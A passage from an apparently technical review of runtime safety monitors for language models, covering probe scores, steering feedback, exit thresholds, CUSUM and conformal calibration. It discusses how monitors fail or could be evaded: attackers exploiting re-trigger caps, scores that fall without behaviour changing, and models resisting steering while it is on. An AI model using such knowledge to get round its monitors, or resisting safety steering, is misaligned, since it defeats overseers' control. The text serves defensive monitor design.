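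When a linear probe reads the layer where steering adds αv, its weighted sum changes by α(w·v). If w·v is −0.9 and α is 2, the sum falls by 1.8, which lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.40 but a score of 0.95 only to 0.76. The correction, like the gap, should therefore be applied to the sum. This correction fails for methods that move every token to a chosen target. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found almost no variation in the steered scores under two such methods, so a reading taken after steering contains little information about the raw state.

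### When a reminder raises the score

Now suppose that the intervention inserts a safety reminder into the conversation, and the reminder's own words about danger raise the score by 0.20. A harmless conversation about pest control has a raw score of 0.60, but a single odd reading of 0.70 triggers the intervention. The reminder then raises the reading from 0.60 to 0.80, and the intervention stays on until the raw score drops below 0.30.

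Here the exit threshold has to go up instead of down. To end the intervention at a raw score of 0.50, it must be 0.70, the same as the entry. If the reminder added 0.30, the exit should be 0.80, above the entry threshold. That looks like a configuration error, but it is the right setting for this shift. One formula covers both cases:

exit threshold = raw score at which the intervention should end + shift

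The shift is −0.40 for the steering and +0.20 for the reminder. A team can estimate each shift by scoring the same texts with and without the intervention. The formula also assumes that the reminder is removed when the intervention ends. If it stays in the transcript, any raw score of 0.50 or more will start a new episode, similar to how earlier flagged text can re-trigger the classifiers in some commercial products.

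### Ways to break the loop

A fixed correction is fragile because the shift varies between conversations. Other remedies avoid relying on it:

| Remedy | Steering example (raw 0.80) | Reminder example (raw 0.60) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the score upstream of the steering | Reads 0.80 and stays on | No help | Earlier layers may give a weaker signal |
| Run a parallel pass without the intervention | Reads 0.80 and stays on | Reads 0.60 and ends below 0.50 | Up to twice the computation |
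| Try a return after a set time | Reads 0.80 and restarts | Reads 0.60 | Some unprotected or discarded tokens |
| Cap the number of re-triggers | Stops the cycle at the cap | No help, since it triggers only once | Someone must choose the final mode |
| Latch until a person resets it | No cycle | Stays on until the reset | Staff time and long false alarms |

Upstream reading works because a transformer layer's activations depend on earlier layers, at the current token and previous ones, but never on later layers. If steering acts at layer 16, a reading taken at that layer just before steering is applied is free of any direct effect, even from the steering of earlier tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) reads the activations at this point. Steering can still affect the reading through the words the model has written, so the paper sets its thresholds with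 steering switched on. Upstream reading can't remove the effect of a reminder either, because a reminder is made of words, which every layer processes.

A parallel pass can leave out both the steering and the reminder, and score the existing text as the unmodified model would process it. But the decision to return to normal depends on what the unmodified model would write next, which this pass doesn't show.

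A trial return tests this by switching the intervention off for a few tokens, reading the score and switching the intervention back on if necessary. The system can hide these tokens from the user until they pass the check. In the steering example, a one-token trial after every 50 steered tokens would leave about 2% of tokens unprotected instead of half. Doubling the wait after each failed trial, from 50 tokens to 100, 200 and 400, reduces this to four tokens in about 750.

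A cap on re-triggers should lock the intervention on. If it locked the system in normal mode, an attacker could set off the alarm a few times and then proceed. A latch that only a person can reset is the simplest and most cautious choice, but it scales badly. If 1% of a million harmless conversations a day triggered it, and each reset took two minutes, staff would spend about 333 hours a day on resets. The reviewer would also need some evidence besides the score, or their decision would only repeat the monitor's result.

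### Steering with continuous feedback

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues let the score set the strength of the steering, which removes the thresholds but not the feedback between steering and score. Suppose the raw score is 0.80 and each reading lowers the next one by k times its own value. With weak feedback (k = 0.5), the readings are 0.80, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55, and they settle near 0.53, which leaves much of the danger in place. With strong feedback (k = 1), they alternate between 0.80 and 0 indefinitely.

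Control engineers call the remaining error a steady-state error and usually correct it with a PID controller. Its proportional term responds to the current error, its integral term to accumulated past errors, and its derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that several common steering methods amount to proportional control alone. In their tests, the proportional term left a persistent error. Adding the integral term removed it but caused overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. However, their feedback runs from layer to layer, and they compute the steering vectors in advance from example prompts, so their method can't respond to a conversation that becomes safe partway through.

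Eshraghi and colleagues apply feedback from token to token. Their controller measures how far the activations fall short of a target and steers each token with probability

p = p₀ + κ_p × (current shortfall) + κ_i × (average recent shortfall)

limited to between 0 and 1. They prove that the loop is stable if steering has a simple linear effect and the two gains, κ_p and κ_i, are small enough. For the first gain, one step's correction must not exceed the part of the state that carries over to the next token.

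Steering about half the tokens achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them when the aim was to make text fearful or sad. When Gemma 2 2B was steered away from toxicity, perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 23.0 without steering to 23.9 with half the tokens steered and 41.2 with all of them steered. However, the method chooses at random whether to steer each token, so it repeatedly switches on and off by design. That may be acceptable for controlling tone, but it is poorly suited to preventing harm that a few unsteered tokens could cause.

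A robot can use a measurement from outside the model. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the steering from the difference between the desired and current values of a physical quantity, such as height. The steering can change the current value only by changing what the robot does. A conversation has no equivalent of height, but a separate classifier that reads only the text would be closer to an outside measurement than a probe on the steered activations.

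### Whether a lower score means less danger

All of these rules rely on the score rising and falling with the danger. But a probe can predict a behaviour well from activity that the model doesn't use to produce it. Steering against such a probe could lower the score without changing the behaviour.

In 2026, an independent researcher tested for this in four model families, with directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each direction had to pass three tests:

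- Detection: the direction separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it.
- Steering: subtracting more of the direction produces less of the behaviour.
- Silencing: removing the activations' component along the direction reduces the behaviour. This tests whether the model needs that direction.

Most directions detected the behaviour well, and all could steer it, but for several, removing the direction did not suppress the behaviour. In Gemma-2, removing a refusal direction built from a simple difference of averages raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. When the researcher corrected the direction for the main source of variation within each group of examples, removing it lowered the rate by 17 points. A check based on the similarity of the original and corrected directions correctly classified all 22 combinations, 17 as usable and five as unusable. But the researcher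 chose the check's cutoff using the same data, so its accuracy on other models and behaviours is uncertain. Another part of the model can also rebuild a signal after it is removed, so a direction may be relevant even if removing it doesn't suppress the behaviour.

Silencing can also make the exit decision independent of the conversation. If the system removes the probe's direction, the weighted sum is always zero and the score depends only on the probe's constant. With the constant of 0.15 from the earlier toy probe, every reading is 0.54, so the score never falls to an exit threshold of 0.50 and the intervention never ends. With a constant of −1, every reading is 0.27 and the intervention ends at the next check. A team that uses the score for exit should therefore read it before the intervention is applied, and should check that steering changes the model's behaviour as well as its score.

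### What remains after steering stops

Switching off an intervention doesn't undo its effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or a short run of tokens starting there, and then stopped. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. In one example, the model's next word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. A brief intervention could also influence how the model formatted its final answer after long reasoning.

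The effect could carry over through the text written so far or through the model's cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to process them again. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) deliberately changes the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt, so that the change affects later tokens. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't establish whether the text or the cache matters more.

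The effects of steering that remain in the cache can accumulate. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards a concept through 20-turn conversations and kept the altered cache throughout. With one common method, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. These tests never switched the steering off, so they don't show how quickly a model recovers once steering stops.

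A full return to normal therefore takes more than setting the steering strength to zero. The system can discard the cache and process the transcript again without steering, which takes extra computation but removes any stored trace of the steering. It can also delete and rewrite the altered text if the user hasn't seen it. Text that the user has read has to stay, and it may affect later scores.

### Models that recover while steering is still on

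A model may also return towards its normal behaviour before anyone ends the intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated at every token. They set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance, as scored by another model. They counted the answers in which the model broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and did better on a later attempt.

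Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. In one steered response, Llama had to explain probability while steering pushed it towards body positions. Its first attempt scored 0, and its second scored 75.

The model can restart an off-topic answer without detecting the steering. When the researchers gave the start of these answers to an unsteered copy, it restarted 7–13.5% of the time and improved in about 95% of those cases. In the matching comparison, the steered model restarted 2–3% of the time and improved in about half of those cases. The test on the unsteered copy is close to a direct test of ending steering in the middle of an answer, because the steering is gone and the altered text remains. Most of the time the unsteered copy didn't openly correct that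 text, although the count misses cases where it returned to the subject without saying so.

Relevant text in the model's context explained only part of the improvement after a correction. In 447 of these episodes, the researchers compared three steered continuations on a separate relevance scale. The continuation scored 8.7 with no relevant text before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 when it was the model's own text after a correction. Switching off 26 internal features linked to self-correction reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features didn't reduce it.

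McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues tested only steering towards irrelevant subjects, but they raise the possibility that models could resist safety steering in the same way. If so, the shift in the score won't stay constant during an episode, and an exit threshold based on the episode's first few tokens will be wrong later. They also found that telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Developers who combine safety steering with a written reminder should test the two together, since a reminder to stay on track could lead the model to resist the steering as well.

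## Setting thresholds and smoothing from error rates and costs

In the examples so far, the intervention started at a score of 0.70, with no reason given for that number. The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss or a needless intervention does and on how rare the danger is. It also depends on smoothing, because the same threshold gives different results on a raw score and on an average.

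### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a conversation is dangerous, F the cost of a needless intervention and M the cost of a miss. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it wastes F whenever the conversation is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Intervening is at least as good when (1 − p)F ≤ pM, which rearranges to

p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a needless intervention (M = 99F), the level is 1%. At p = 3%, doing nothing costs 2.97F on average and intervening costs 0.97F, so the system should intervene even though the conversation is probably harmless. Elkan (2001) derives a more general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

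The rule assumes that p is a real probability and that the intervention prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share r, rM replaces M. With r = 0.8, roughly what Han and colleagues reported for their refusal-trained final layer, the 1% level rises to 1.25%. With r = 0, it rises to 100%, because an intervention that prevents no harm is never worthwhile.

### Reversible interventions and long episodes

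A reversible intervention does less damage when it is wrong, so F is smaller and the entry threshold can be lower. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 units and each response below would prevent the harm equally well. The costs are invented:

| Response | Cost when needless | Level at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| Close the account | 250 | 20% |
| Hand the conversation to a weaker model | 10 | 1% |
| Run a second check on the answer | 0.1 | 0.01% |

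But a reversible intervention is cheap only if it ends soon. Over a long run of harmless text,

share of harmless time lost = false entries per token × mean episode length

With one false entry per 10,000 tokens, episodes of 20 tokens cover 0.2% of harmless text, and episodes of 1,000 tokens cover 10%. If F grows in proportion to episode length and M stays fixed at 99 times the F of a 20-token episode, the cost rule puts the entry threshold at 1% for 20 tokens, 9% for 200 and 34% for 1,000. The right entry threshold therefore depends on the exit rule. A wide gap, a long hold time or a latch raises F by making each false alarm last longer, so a team that adds one should reconsider the entry threshold.

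The number of separate warnings can overstate or understate how much an intervention would disrupt a task. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, applied a probe to the activations of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. On ordinary episodes, the probe raised 3.32 separate warnings per episode, but warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps. Little time would be lost if each warning only slowed the robot briefly, but much more would be lost if each one stopped the task. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since the robot failed 43 of 100 ordinary episodes in the main runs.

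Switching can also have a cost of its own, such as processing the transcript again to clear a steered cache. Suppose the intervention costs a per harmless token, saves b per dangerous token, costs s at each switch, and the present situation will last about L tokens. The system should then

- start when p ≥ (a + s/L) / (a + b)
- stop when p ≤ (a − s/L) / (a + b)

With a = 1, b = 99, s = 10 and L = 20, the intervention starts at 1.5% and stops at 0.5%. This gap would be worth having even if the score had no noise, and noise may require a wider one.

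### When danger is rare

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones with a false-positive rate of 0.05% per conversation. Out of a million conversations, 100 are dangerous, and the intervention triggers on 90 of these and on about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 590 triggers, or about 15%, are correct.

At M = 99F, a 15% chance of danger still easily justifies intervening, though it falls short of the 20% level for closing accounts in the table. On the same traffic, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, which caught 43% of high-stakes texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, would trigger about 10,000 times and be correct in only 43 of those cases. Intervening would then be justified only if a miss were more than about 230 times as bad as a false alarm.

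These percentages are averages over all triggers. A conversation that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be dangerous than one far above it, and the cost rule applies to the borderline case. Overall, 15% of a monitor's triggers can be correct even though most triggers near the threshold aren't worth acting on.

Rarity also changes what a score means. Many developers train probes on roughly equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, so even a well-calibrated score gives the probability of danger in that mixture. Elkan proves how to correct a probability for a new base rate, provided that the dangerous cases still look like the dangerous training cases and the harmless ones like the harmless ones. In terms of odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger, the correction is

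odds in use = odds from the score × (base odds in use ÷ base odds in training)

If half the training examples are dangerous but only one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous in use, the correction divides the odds by 9,999. A score of 0.70 then means a chance of about 1 in 4,300 that the conversation is dangerous, and a score of 0.99 means a chance of about 1%. The cost rule's 1% level corresponds to an entry threshold of about 0.99 on this probe. A team that set the threshold to 0.01 on the probe's uncorrected score would intervene in a large share of harmless conversations.

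Calibration is also hardest to check at very high scores, because few examples reach them. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases well, and recommends finding a threshold for them by experiment.

Good ranking isn't enough either. Mahato and Ren's probe had an AUROC of 0.972, meaning that in failed episodes it scored a random step shortly before the failure above a random earlier step 97.2% of the time. It still raised more than three warnings per ordinary episode. Gao cites an earlier monitor, PrefixGuard, that also ranked cases well on four sets of agent tasks but gave few useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

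### Many readings of the same response

With a false-positive rate of only 0.01% per token, a harmless response of 2,000 tokens has a 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one false trigger, by the earlier formula for independent readings. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a per-token rate of about 0.0005%, or one in 200,000.

Correlated scores reduce the share of responses that falsely trigger the intervention, because false readings then arrive in clusters. Suppose they come in runs of 20 tokens, perhaps because one alarming phrase keeps the score high. The same 0.01% of tokens are above the threshold, but they form a twentieth as many separate runs, so about 1% of responses trigger the intervention instead of 18%. Each false episode will probably last longer, though, so the correlation reduces the number of interruptions more than the time lost.

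The share of harmless responses that trigger an intervention depends on how scores cluster above the threshold, which the per-token false positive rate doesn't measure. A team can measure this share by running the monitor on harmless responses of realistic length and counting how many trigger the intervention at least once. The team has to repeat the count if responses get longer.

### Averages and votes

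An exponential moving average updates at each token with

new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × new score

A weight of w = 2/17 corresponds roughly to a 16-token window. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average rises to 0.12, 0.22 and 0.31 over the first three tokens and passes 0.70 at the tenth. Smaller jumps take longer. If the score jumps only to 0.80, the average takes 17 tokens to reach 0.70, and if the score jumps to exactly 0.70, the average never reaches it. A threshold chosen for the raw score is therefore too high for the average in moderately dangerous cases.

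Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* shows that, if the readings are independent, the variance of the average is w/(2 − w) times theirs. For w = 2/17 this is one sixteenth, so the typical size of the noise shrinks to a quarter. Averaging also cuts the movement that independent noise causes between neighbouring tokens to about a twelfth, which considerably lowers the earlier limit on the number of switches, 1 + V/h.

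Correlation between errors removes much of this benefit. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically with distance, the same average reduces the noise only to 40% of its original size. With a correlation of 0.94, it reduces the noise only to 82%, for the same delay. A longer window would reduce the noise further but lengthen the delay. If steps vary widely in duration, the decay may also need to depend on elapsed time instead of the number of steps.

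A rolling mean gives equal weight to each of the last n scores. With n = 16, it also reduces independent noise to a quarter, and after the scores jump from 0 to 1 it takes 12 tokens to reach 0.70. A reading has no effect on the rolling mean after 16 tokens, whereas the exponential average still gives about 14% of its weight to older readings. One extreme reading can raise the rolling mean by at most 1/16, or about 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the exponential average. The rolling mean uses slightly more memory, because the system must store the last 16 scores. Both kinds of average are used with probes.

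A "k of the last n" rule instead counts how many recent raw scores exceed the threshold. It might start the intervention when at least three of the last five do. If each harmless score has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, about one five-token window in 100,000 triggers the intervention. If each dangerous score has an independent 60% chance, 68% of windows trigger it. A single very high score can't start the intervention under this rule, but a phrase that raises three neighbouring scores can. The rule also ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold, so 0.71 counts the same as 0.99.

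The effect of the vote depends on whether it replaces the single-reading trigger or is added to it. Factories often add alarms for patterns, such as seven readings in a row on one side of the average. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this catches small changes sooner but makes false alarms much more frequent. Montana State University warns against applying such patterns to an exponential average, because the averaging makes neighbouring values strongly correlated, so long runs on one side are normal.

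### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up how far the scores exceed a reference level k:

g = max(0, g + x − k)

Here x is the latest score. The total g starts at zero and can't go below it, and the alarm fires when g reaches a limit. The usual choice for k is halfway between the typical harmless score and the typical dangerous one, so g tends to fall in harmless text and rise in dangerous text.

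With k = 0.60 and a limit of 0.30, the ten scores from the first example (0.62, 0.71, 0.68, 0.73, 0.66, 0.74, 0.69, 0.58, 0.45 and 0.40) give these totals:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The intervention starts at step 4, after several moderately high scores. CUSUM is well suited to starting an intervention but poorly suited to ending one, because the total keeps growing for as long as the danger lasts. After 100 tokens at 0.70, the total would be 10. If the score then dropped to 0.40, the total would take 49 tokens to fall below the limit. A second CUSUM that adds up k − x during the intervention avoids this delay. With the same settings, it would reach its limit after two tokens at 0.40. In practice, it would probably be better to set a higher limit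 for ending than for starting.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares CUSUM with an alarm on single readings and with an exponential average. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm, when the readings are independent and normally distributed and their mean shifts by some number of standard deviations:

| Shift in the mean | Single reading, limit of 3 standard deviations | CUSUM | Exponential average, w = 0.2 |
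|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and the exponential average perform almost identically here, and both detect small shifts about four times as fast as the single reading. The single reading is slightly faster for large shifts, so factories often run it alongside a CUSUM. A safety monitor could do the same, with a very high threshold on the raw score to catch a sudden dangerous request and a CUSUM to catch danger that builds up gradually. The two would need a shared limit on false alarms, because either can trigger the intervention.

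The chapter also describes a head start for use after a repair, when engineers aren't sure that the fault is gone. Starting the total at half its limit cuts the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, but false alarms come every 430 readings instead of every 465. A head start would suit the first tokens after an intervention ends, but it could make the system flicker more if the score is very noisy.

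*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM across conversation turns to catch attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations before adding the result to a running total. When the total is high but below the limit, the system runs a further check. Subtracting the harmless average, rather than a value halfway between the harmless and dangerous averages, makes the total more sensitive, but the total then has no tendency to fall during harmless conversations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from turn to turn, the total will typically be about 8 after 100 harmless turns. Systems with long conversations therefore need to subtract a higher value or reset the total regularly.

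### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

Any rule of this kind can react faster if we accept more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the data shift by only a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. A CUSUM with a limit of 2 detected the shift 60 readings later. A limit of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it raised a false alarm at reading 112.

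In 1971 the American statistician Gary Lorden worked out how good the trade-off can be. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, recounts, he measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs and delay by its average in the worst case. If there are on average γ readings before a false alarm, the delay of any rule is at least about

ln(γ) / D

D is the average evidence from one reading once the danger has started, measured as the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is under danger than under normal conditions. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become very rare, if the readings are independent and the designer knows both distributions.

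For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5. The formula then gives a delay of about 15 tokens with one false alarm every 2,000 tokens, and about 24 with one every 200,000. Reducing false alarms a hundredfold adds only nine tokens of delay, whereas halving D doubles the delay. If this carries over to probes, a more informative score would reduce delay much more than a looser threshold would.

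Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested the formula on language-model output. He used 2,700 texts in which people had marked invented statements, and measured how many tokens passed between the start of the first one and the alarm. His detectors read text statistics, token probabilities and checks against the source text, not activations. He set them to allow one false alarm per 100 tokens on average:

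| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score on each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score on each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Theoretical limit | 1.3 tokens | – |

The third detector improved on the first by 19 tokens. Itkin attributes about 13 of those tokens to the better score on each token and 4.5 to adding up evidence. Rescaling the scores did not change the rate at which evidence accumulated. When he counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

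The gap between 11.5 and 1.3 tokens is partly due to the formula treating readings as independent, when the recurrent network's scores on accurate text had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens. The limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens would allow about 20 in a 2,000-token response, so a usable safety monitor would have to be stricter and would probably catch fewer cases or catch them later. Itkin looked only at the first alarm in each text and left open how to re-arm a detector after an episode ends.

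### Calibrating on held-out responses

Because the formulas depend on assumptions that real scores violate, a team needs to set the threshold on labelled responses that it didn't use to train the probe. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) does this with conformal risk control, which turns a limit on errors into a threshold without assuming a particular distribution of scores.

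Their alarm latches the first time the score crosses a single fixed threshold. A harmless response therefore triggers exactly when its most dangerous-looking reading crosses the threshold, and the calibration counts responses, not tokens. If c of n harmless calibration responses trigger and the target false-positive rate is ε, the method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(c + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

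With 999 harmless responses and a target of 1%, up to nine may trigger the intervention. Adding 1 to the count allows for the next response. The method needs at least 99 harmless responses for a target of 1% and 1,999 for 0.05%.

This guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too sensitive. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which uses an upper confidence bound to keep the false-trigger rate below the target for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. By an exact binomial calculation, 95% confidence in the 1% target requires that at most four of the 999 harmless responses trigger, instead of nine. At the same confidence, a 0.05% target would need about 6,000 harmless responses with no triggers.

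They compared both versions with the e-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka and colleagues published in 2025. At each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failed response than in a successful one. If the estimates are exact, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/ε in a successful response is at most ε, however long the response is. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm fires at a ratio of 100. The e-valuator has to learn a separate estimator for each step. A variant sets the final threshold from additional held-out responses.

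In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems, with success rates of 90% and 26%, while a separate model scored each step. The single threshold kept to its false-alarm targets, but the basic e-valuator exceeded them on Mistral at targets of 5% and 10%. The e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions overall but raised the alarm much later than the single threshold, which did so about halfway through. This measure of delay counts only the solutions that each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late can look slower than it is.

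In the second experiment, on harmful conversations, the quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset using a classifier trained to spot harm token by token, but less than 80% in another using Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. On the mathematics problems, replacing the separate model with the generating model's own token probabilities reduced the share of Mistral's errors caught from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm target near 30%. Token probabilities are an internal signal but not a probe, so this doesn't show that probes would do as badly.

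The study supports a simple threshold as a starting point, but its target false-positive rates were far too high for a product in which dangerous conversations are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a detector that caught every dangerous one but had a 5% false-positive rate would be right in only about 0.2% of its triggers.

The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms, by calibrating on dangerous responses and choosing the least sensitive threshold that meets the target. The false alarm rate then depends on how well the score separates dangerous responses from safe ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows how high this rate can be for an agent's tool calls, where the danger was that an attacker's hidden instructions had altered a field. The calibrated rule kept violations within the set limit, but it intervened needlessly 84% of the time with a nearly uninformative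 score and still 77% of the time with a better one (AUROC 0.74).

### When the guarantee fails

Conformal methods assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Successive tokens don't satisfy this, since each depends on the ones before it. Suppose a team pools 200,000 tokens from 100 harmless responses, which carry roughly as much information as 100 independent cases, and sets the threshold so that 20 tokens exceed it, a rate of 0.01%. If all 20 came from one response about poisonous plants, the threshold depends on a single response, and another 100 responses might contain none or three like it.

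Treating each whole response or conversation as one case solves the problem of dependence between its readings. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, calibrates on complete machine histories. Its proof assumes that the histories are exchangeable, but makes no assumption about how readings within a history depend on each other. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses complete successful robot runs to set a threshold that changes from step to step. A changing threshold would help if scores tend to drift upward during long harmless responses, since a fixed threshold can't allow for that drift.

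The remaining assumption is hard to defend for a deployed chatbot. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier answers, search results change, tools create feedback loops and developers update the model. An attacker who searches for harmless-looking wording also changes the distribution on purpose. Xie recommends running change detection on the monitor's own statistics, such as its error rate, and recalibrating when those statistics shift.

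The guarantee also holds only on average across conversations. A false-positive rate of 1% overall could mean 0.5% for most conversations and 10.5% for the one in 20 that concern medicine or computer security. A team can calibrate separately for each group, but it then needs harmless examples from each.

If an intervention can end and restart, logs recorded with it switched off can be used to calibrate only the first entry, because the intervention may change every later score. The number of re-entries and the total time lost have to be measured in conversations where the intervention ran with the same smoothing, gap and hold time that users will get.

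## Experiments that switch an intervention on and off during generation

Hu and colleagues compared several gaps while their intervention was running. Their system, HALMES, works on vision-language models, which write text about images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. It has the same parts as a safety monitor, apart from its target and its score. It targets these invented objects instead of dangerous content, and its score comes from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on the image, the prompt and the earlier text.

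The altered mode is contrastive decoding. At each token the model makes two predictions, one from the real input and one from a distorted version of it. The distorted version makes the model rely more on which words usually go together, so subtracting it suppresses objects that the model expects but can't see. The formula for each candidate word is

final score = (1 + α) × score from the real input − α × score from the distorted input

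With α = 1, the word "fork" gets a final score of 1.0 if it scores 2.0 on the real image and 3.0 on the distorted one. The word "plate", with scores of 2.5 and 1.5, gets a final score of 3.5, so the model writes about the plate.

HALMES decides at every token whether to use this formula:

1. It records 1,156 attention measurements, nearly all of them the share of attention that one part of the model gives to the image.
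2. It summarises them over a window of recent tokens by their averages, spread, trend and maximum, and a small neural network turns the summary into a risk score from 0 to 1.
3. In normal mode, each score above the upper threshold adds one to a warm-up counter. Contrastive decoding starts when the counter reaches a preset limit.
4. In altered mode, each score below the lower threshold adds one to a cool-down counter, and normal decoding resumes when that counter reaches its limit.

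The rule therefore combines smoothing, a gap and a short delay before each switch. The delay requires repeated evidence, unlike a hold time, which sets a minimum stay. The published pseudocode doesn't specify whether a low score resets the warm-up counter, which greatly affects how often the intervention switches on by mistake. If the limit is three and each harmless token has an independent 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, a false start happens about once in a million tokens when the three high scores must be consecutive, but after about 300 tokens when they can be scattered.

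### Can the calibration results be trusted?

To choose the thresholds, Hu and colleagues used stretches of text leading up to an object noun. For each gap, they looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most stretches before invented objects while flagging no more than a set share of the normal ones. This share is a false-positive rate per stretch, not per token or response. They then ran six settings with the model Qwen3-VL-8B on held-out images from a benchmark called AMBER:

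| False-positive budget | Gap | Responses with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that were invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 45% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 31% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 46% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 46% | 9.5% |
| 15% | 0.10 | 49% | 10.7% |

The main experiments use the gap of 0.10, which had the best measured rate, but chance could plausibly explain the differences between the four gaps. All six rates in the third column are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images. With 100 images, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 41% for the best setting and from 32% to 51% for the setting with no gap. A standard test of whether all four gaps have the same true rate gives a p-value of about 0.12.

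That test treats the four results as independent, but they come from the same images, so a paired comparison could be more sensitive. The 10-point difference between no gap and a gap of 0.10 would be statistically significant if at most 20 of the 100 images changed outcome between the two settings, but Hu and colleagues don't report how many did.

The pattern across gap sizes is also odd. If a gap of 0.10 helps because it prevents needless switching, gaps of 0.05 and 0.15 should help somewhat too, but both did slightly worse than no gap. The last column isn't independent evidence, because it counts the same inventions in the same responses.

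The best of six noisy results also tends to look better than it really is, and the main experiments suggest that this happened. On 300 other AMBER images, with the same model and the same kind of contrastive decoding, the chosen setting produced inventions in 37.3% of responses. Leaving contrastive decoding on throughout gave the same rate, and never using it gave 35% to 36%. The 5% budget's advantage over the looser ones is larger, at 15 and 18 points, but it depends on the same 31% result and would shrink to 9 and 12 points if the true rate were about 37%.

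Even a reliable difference would be hard to attribute to the gap, because the procedure chooses the thresholds again for each gap and may also have moved the entry threshold. Hu and colleagues also don't report how often the system switched, so we can't tell from the table whether a gap reduced flicker. A better test would fix the entry threshold, vary only the exit threshold and log every switch. It would need about 360 images per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 31% and 41%, or fewer with a paired analysis.

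### Choosing the moment or just intervening less

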